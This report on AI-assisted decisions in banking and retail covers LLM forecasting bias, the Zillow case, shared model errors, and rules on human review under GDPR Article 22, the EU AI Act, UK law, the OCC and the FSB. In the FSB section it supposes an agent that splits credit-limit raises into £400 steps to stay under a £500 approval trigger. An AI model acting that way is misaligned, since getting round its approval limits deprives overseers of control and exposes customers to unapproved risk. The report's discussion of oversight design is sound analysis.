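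This optimism fits how LLMs forecast on their own. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that LLMs forecast that recent trends in share prices will continue, although short-term trends tend to reverse. The LLMs' forecasts are also too optimistic, and their forecast ranges are too narrow. In the paper's 2024 version, GPT-4 predicted an average return of 2.2 per cent for the next month, which would compound to about 30 per cent a year.

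Executives are overconfident too. That version cites an earlier survey in which finance chiefs gave ranges for the market's return that they were 80 per cent sure of, but the actual return fell inside them only 36 per cent of the time. GPT-4's ranges were also off, but by much less. An executive who uses an LLM may therefore get a more realistic range but also adopt its optimism about the average.

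*Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) also found that AI can increase confidence without improving judgement. In the experiment, 976 managers worked on a strategic problem with no AI, with GPT-4o, or with a system of three specialised assistants built around a particular method of strategic reasoning. Both kinds of AI made managers more confident. Experts rated work done with GPT-4o as modestly better than work done without AI, but the specialised system brought no improvement on average. The specialised system did help experienced managers, without inflating their confidence. Highly educated participants, such as those with doctorates, became more confident without producing better work.

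Kanis, Mann and Stumpf-Wollersheim (2026), in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, asked 348 people which of two start-ups would do better. Using an LLM changed which factors people considered, but did not significantly change how often they were right. It also made them feel more overloaded with information and less attached to their own reasoning. A board may take a longer list of considerations as a sign of better analysis, but this experiment does not support that inference.

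The best evidence on real businesses comes from Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly gave some of 640 entrepreneurs access to an assistant based on GPT-4, then tracked their revenue and profit. The journal version reports no clear average effect. The assistant made performance nearly 10 per cent worse for owners whose businesses had been doing badly, but may have improved it by more than 15 per cent for those who had been doing well.

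The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. The weaker owners' problem, like the loan officer's, looks like discrimination loss. These owners chose badly even though a small business can test a price cut for a week. A board that gets one attempt at an acquisition has even less chance to learn which advice to ignore.

Most of these trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and results for managers working with models from 2026 are hard to find. In one trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry, at least 400 experienced managers from medical technology and biotech will judge acquisitions. The comparison group will use web search, a second group GPT-5.4 and a third an agent system, so the trial should show what the AI adds to the information managers could find themselves.

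### Zillow's home-buying business

The American property website Zillow is a well-known case of a company that built a business around a forecasting model and lost money on it. Its Zillow Offers division bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them. On 2 November 2021 the company announced that it would close the division and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company expected.

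Buying thousands of homes did not protect against forecast errors that affected all of them at once. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 homes at $350,000 each, and its forecasts are typically out by 5 per cent, or $17,500. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically out by about $1.75 million. If every forecast is 5 per cent too high because the whole market has slowed, the firm loses $175 million. The strategic decision was to scale up a business exposed to such market-wide errors.

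It is much less clear how far staff relied on the model. Zillow's announcement shows that the company overpaid for homes and blamed its forecasts, but not how often employees changed the model's prices or whether their changes helped. *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that the company had deliberately raised its offers earlier in the year to buy more homes. If so, part of the loss came from a management target and may have had little to do with automation bias.

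Another possible cause is that owners accept high offers more often than low ones, so a firm can overpay even if its forecasts are accurate on average and its staff are careful. Suppose half of a firm's offers are $10,000 too high and half are $10,000 too low. If owners accept 60 per cent of the high offers and 20 per cent of the low ones, the firm overpays by an average of $5,000 on the homes it buys. Whether this happened at Zillow is conjecture, but any firm with a pricing model should test it on completed purchases as well as on all the homes it valued.

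### When competitors use the same models

A model's error can affect every firm in a market, just as it can affect every home in a portfolio. Suppose five banks each consult a model that has a 10 per cent chance of badly underestimating defaults in a new region. If the models err independently, the chance that all five banks are wrong is 1 in 100,000, but if the banks use the same model, it is 1 in 10. Each bank faces the same 10 per cent risk either way, so none has a reason of its own to worry about sharing a model, even though the region may lose all its lenders at once if they do.

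Supervisors have warned about this, and there is some evidence that LLMs share errors. If two models' rankings each have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome and their errors are unrelated, the rankings should correlate with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the Kickstarter test, the rankings from most of the GPT-5 models correlated at about 0.7 with the outcome but at 0.80 to 0.97 with one another, so the models must have misjudged many of the same projects.

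Using a model from another developer helps only partly. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde combined Gemini 2.5 Pro (correlation 0.74) with GPT-5 Mini (0.71). If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the combination should have reached about 0.83, but it reached only 0.77. This estimate is rough because it is based on 30 projects, but it fits the battery simulation, where late-2025 models from three developers all leaned towards the established business. Three competitors who each consulted a different model might all have neglected the new technology.

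None of this shows that real firms have made the same strategic mistake because they used the same LLM, and direct evidence of that is hard to find. Firms add their own data and ask different questions, which could make the advice they get less alike. Kanis and colleagues cite a study in which people who wrote with an LLM produced texts that were more enjoyable but more alike. In another study they cite, on finding solutions to a problem, careful prompting made the LLM's output more varied.

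Shared advice can also do harm when the forecast is right. If several retailers learn that the north will grow and all build there, they will compete for the same land and staff. In the warehouse example, suppose this raises the cost of the northern building from £1.0 million to £1.3 million a year. The northern site would then be cheaper than the halfway one only if the north's chance of growing were above 75 per cent, rather than 37.5 per cent.

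## Showing that human review is real: law and supervision

A bank that refuses a loan may have to show the applicant, a regulator or a court that a person really made the decision, whereas a retailer that builds a warehouse in the wrong place answers mainly to its owners. In the European Union, the rules that apply to a refusal can depend on how much staff rely on an AI tool, so records kept to measure reliance can become legal evidence.

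### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ, after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA told OQ in outline how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023).

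The case turned on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person explicitly consents, or a law permits them and protects the person's interests. When it relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, notes that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they don't know about it.

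The court gave the word "decision" a broad meaning that includes calculating a score. Software alone had produced OQ's score, so the processing was automated. The score also had a significant effect because a poor one led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases", as TLT explains in *Schufa case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*. The court rejected the idea that scoring was only preparation for the bank's decision. It warned that this reading would leave a gap in legal protection, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The agency could claim that it had decided nothing, while the bank could point to an employee who had signed the refusal.

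Producing a credit score is therefore an automated decision in itself if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As MediaLaws notes in *The Schufa ruling*, whether Article 22 applies depends mainly on lenders' behaviour, so the same score can be covered when one lender uses it and not when another does. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had played a determining role in the lender's refusal of OQ.

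The court set no percentage. Under the assumption used earlier, officers at the Chinese small-business lender overturned about 38 per cent of the tool's recommended refusals (60.9 out of 160.9). A European lender with that record could credibly deny that it draws strongly on the score. A lender whose officers overturn 2 per cent would find this much harder, even if the tool is excellent and the officers read every page. It is unsettled whether proof of careful review would be enough in that case.

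The question is simpler for a bank that calculates its own scores. If its officers confirm refusals without considering them, the bank itself is making automated decisions.

In the set-up suggested for the loan officer, the tool refuses most applications above the referral band without review. Under Article 22, the bank can either send all of these to officers before refusing them, or rely on one of the exceptions and review a refusal when the applicant asks. Suppose the tool refuses 300 applicants a month whose chance of default is about 30 per cent. On the earlier figures, a review costs £40 and is worth £18 on average, so reviewing all 300 would lose the bank £6,600. If only 30 applicants ask for a review, and one in five of them has a 4 per cent chance of default, each review is worth £72 on average and the bank gains £960.

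The second route works best if the applicants who ask are those whose files contain mistakes. It protects them only if the refusal letter explains how to ask and what the decision was based on. In a 2025 case about the Austrian business of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU ruled that people can demand an explanation they can understand of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

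### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act regulates certain tools whether or not a person reviews their output. It classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The loan officer's tool is therefore high-risk, but most payment-screening tools and models that score only limited companies are not. The Act also exempts some tools that only prepare a decision, but not those that profile people, so a vendor can't use this exemption for a credit score.

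Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. The bank that uses the tool must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

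Skitka's flight experiment suggested that making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to reduce their errors. A bank could teach every officer what the bias is and still catch no more errors. The requirement that oversight be effective is more demanding, because a regulator can ask the bank for evidence that its oversight works.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and delayed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so a European lender still has to consider now whether its human reviews are real.

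### The British test

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

For most kinds of data, the Act also replaced a ban on automated decisions, which had some exceptions, with a rule that allows them if safeguards are in place. A bank may refuse loans automatically if it tells applicants about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

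A British bank therefore has less reason than a European one to present an automated refusal as a human decision, but it must still know whether a refusal is automated, because the safeguards apply only to automated decisions. The ICO's draft guidance requires active human involvement before the decision takes effect. Reading the file is not enough if the officer has no power to change the result, as when the bank's policy obliges officers to refuse everyone above a cut-off.

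The FCA has not added detailed rules of its own. One of its executives told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the regulator does not intend to "introduce prescriptive AI rules", according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025). The FCA relies on existing duties, including those that make named senior managers accountable for parts of a firm's business.

### American guidance

US federal law has no general equivalent of Article 22. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant who is refused credit can obtain the specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision, but has no general right to human review. Bank supervisors instead examine how banks manage their models.

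From 2011, the main text was SR 11-7, a guidance document known by its Federal Reserve number. Three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition covers the loan officer's default model, but the agencies left out generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so an LLM that drafts her credit proposals is not covered.

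The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and say they will not criticise a bank for not complying with it. They plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI the guidance leaves out. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that bankers must settle many questions about agents for themselves until the agencies go further.

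On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for bank examiners. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers of risk. Tier 1, the highest, covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Tier 4 covers systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), Tier 1 includes instant credit decisions and payment bots that act on their own.

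*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (Steptoe, 2026) lists seven factors that examiners can consider when placing a use in a tier: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability and provenance. The technology matters less than what the bank allows it to do. If a bank lets its drafting assistant send refusal letters without approval, the risk rises even though the model is unchanged.

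The OCC also warns against treating review as a formality. According to the National Law Review, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does, and merely clicking a button may not count. This warning is part of a framework for generative and agentic AI, so it does not formally cover an officer who confirms scores from a conventional model, although the reasoning applies equally well to her.

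The framework guides examiners but does not bind banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to it during inspections, so a bank that ignores it may be unprepared for their questions.

### When an agent needs approval

In its draft practices of June 2026, the Financial Stability Board called human oversight meaningful when people have sufficient ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The OCC's list omits incentive, although an officer with all the necessary powers can still avoid using them for fear of blame. The Board also recommended tracking overrides and investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's proposals, or who override them so often that the agent must be faulty.

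For agents, the June draft suggested human approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the task people originally set, and approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the final version, published on 15 October, calls for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval and describes more intensive oversight as critical in higher-risk uses. The draft already suggested approval at set points, so the change is mainly in emphasis.

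The FSB also dropped its suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Suppose a bank lets an agent raise a customer's credit limit by up to £500 at a time without approval. An employee would probably realise that five increases of £400 in a week defeat the purpose of the rule, but an agent trying to reduce complaints might make them. The trigger for approval should therefore be based on the total increase over, say, three months.

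A bank should also review its triggers whenever it changes the agent. The final report notes that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

The FSB can't bind firms, and it presented its draft as a menu of practices. In its response, GFMA (2026), a trade body for financial firms, asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive. Under this approach, a bank could set the trigger for human approval so high that it never applies. To detect this, a supervisor would have to look at how often the agent stopped for approval.

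In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, proposed guidelines under which firms would assess each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. A firm that rates its reliance as low because people check the output would need evidence of those checks.

### The auditor's file

These rules differ in legal force, but a bank can meet most of their evidence requirements with one set of records. Steptoe suggests that examiners may want to see risk assessments, limits on what a system may do alone, test results, procedures for overrides, and records of incidents and how the bank corrected them. To check whether loan officers really review recommendations, an auditor could ask for the following.

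| What the bank must show | Records to request | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Written powers to change the result, and examples of overrides that stood | Managers reverse most overrides |
| Information | The screen as the officer saw it, the documents, and a list of what the tool doesn't know | The officer sees only "refuse" |
| Time | Files per officer per day, time stamps and staffing at busy periods | An officer confirms 50 refusals in ten minutes |
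| Incentive | Targets, pay rules and what happened after mistaken overrides | Slow reviews cost officers a bonus, and missed errors cost them nothing |
| Override records | The recommendation, the final decision and the reason, for acceptances as well as overrides | Officers give reasons only when they disagree |
| Tests | Results on planted errors and on correct recommendations | The last test predates the current model |

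The auditor can work out how much time reviewers have for each case before opening any files. Suppose two underwriters at the insurer that receives about 4,000 requests a month each spend 130 hours a month on drafted assessments. They would have just under four minutes for each one. If reading the source documents takes ten minutes, they can't be checking every draft properly, even if the procedure manual requires it.

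Accepted recommendations need more attention than overrides, because rubber-stamping would occur among them. Suppose an auditor randomly selects 60 cases in which a reviewer accepted a recommendation to refuse an applicant, and looks for signs of review, such as opened documents, a phone call or a note about the applicant. If all 60 show such signs, probably fewer than 5 per cent of all accepted refusals lack them. If six lack them, the share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 per cent, and the auditor should draw a larger sample.

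Officers may open documents without reading them, especially once they know their clicks are counted. Test files with known errors are therefore stronger evidence of real review than time stamps. But catching obvious errors in a quiet week is weak evidence that officers review carefully in a busy one, so the bank should also record when it ran the tests and how it chose the errors.

The bank also has to keep its records until it knows how the loans turned out, because without them it cannot tell whether overriding a recommendation was right. The AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to keep the system's logs for at least six months, but many loans go bad later than that. Data-protection law also limits how long the bank may keep personal data, so the bank should state why it needs each record and delete or anonymise it once the loan has ended.

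### Does compulsory review add control?

Critics argue that a legal requirement for human review can add cost and error without improving control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argued that such policies can also make a flawed tool look legitimate and shift responsibility from the people who chose it to those who operate it.

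The evidence on reliance considerably strengthens this objection. In the earlier example of 1,000 loan files, the officer using the tool got 15 fewer right than the tool alone would have. If each review costs £40, the bank pays £40,000 for less accurate decisions, and applicants may believe that the human review has protected them.

One reply is that review has purposes besides average accuracy. Suppose a credit file contains a default that belongs to another person with the same name. A tool can be accurate on average and still refuse this applicant every time, because nothing in its data reveals the mistake. The applicant needs someone who can look at a new document and change the result. That correction would barely change accuracy measured over 1,000 files.

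The law is also less strict than the objection suggests. Article 22 and its British replacement both allow some automated decisions if people can challenge them. The AI Act requires human oversight suited to the risk and context, which need not mean that a person approves each decision. A bank whose officers do not improve on the tool's decisions can stop sending them every file and have them handle challenges, follow up on missing documents and check files at random.

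The objection is strongest against the token reviewer, whom a bank employs mainly to keep its decisions outside Article 22. The law gives banks an incentive to do this, since a cursory approval may cost less than a proper process for challenges. Green would require organisations to show that people can perform the oversight before relying on it. A bank would then have to test whether its officers can catch the tool's errors without rejecting too many correct recommendations, since adding more sign-offs will not help if they can't.

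### What reaches logistics

Much less of this law applies to the store planner. Article 22 does not cover an order for 120 cartons of yoghurt because it is not a decision about a person. The AI Act does not treat ordering tools as high-risk, and banking guidance does not apply to retailers. A supermarket that lets software place every order has no general legal duty to show that a planner reviewed the orders.

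The position changes when a tool makes decisions about workers. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions under Article 22. A carrier that suspends drivers on a tool's advice needs much the same records of human review as a bank that refuses loans in the same way.

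The AI Act also classifies some tools for managing workers as high-risk, including those that monitor and evaluate performance or allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits. A routing tool probably falls into this category if it gives the hardest routes to drivers who have worked fastest in the past, but normally would not if it assigns stops by each van's position and free space. The rules for these tools also apply from 2 December 2027.

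The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for companies that organise work through an app, such as many food-delivery services. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must assess the effects of its automated systems at least every two years. The people who oversee those systems must have the authority to override them, and the company may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. This protection addresses the fear of blame for overrides, but the directive doesn't cover a supermarket's employed planners.

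Some US state laws regulate the targets that software sets. California, for example, requires operators of large warehouses to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that prevent workers from taking rest breaks.

The way a retailer uses its records can also bring an ordering tool closer to falling under these rules. Studying overrides to improve forecasts is a way of evaluating the tool, but the rules on managing workers may apply if an AI system uses the same log to rank planners and decide who keeps their job, because the retailer is then evaluating people.
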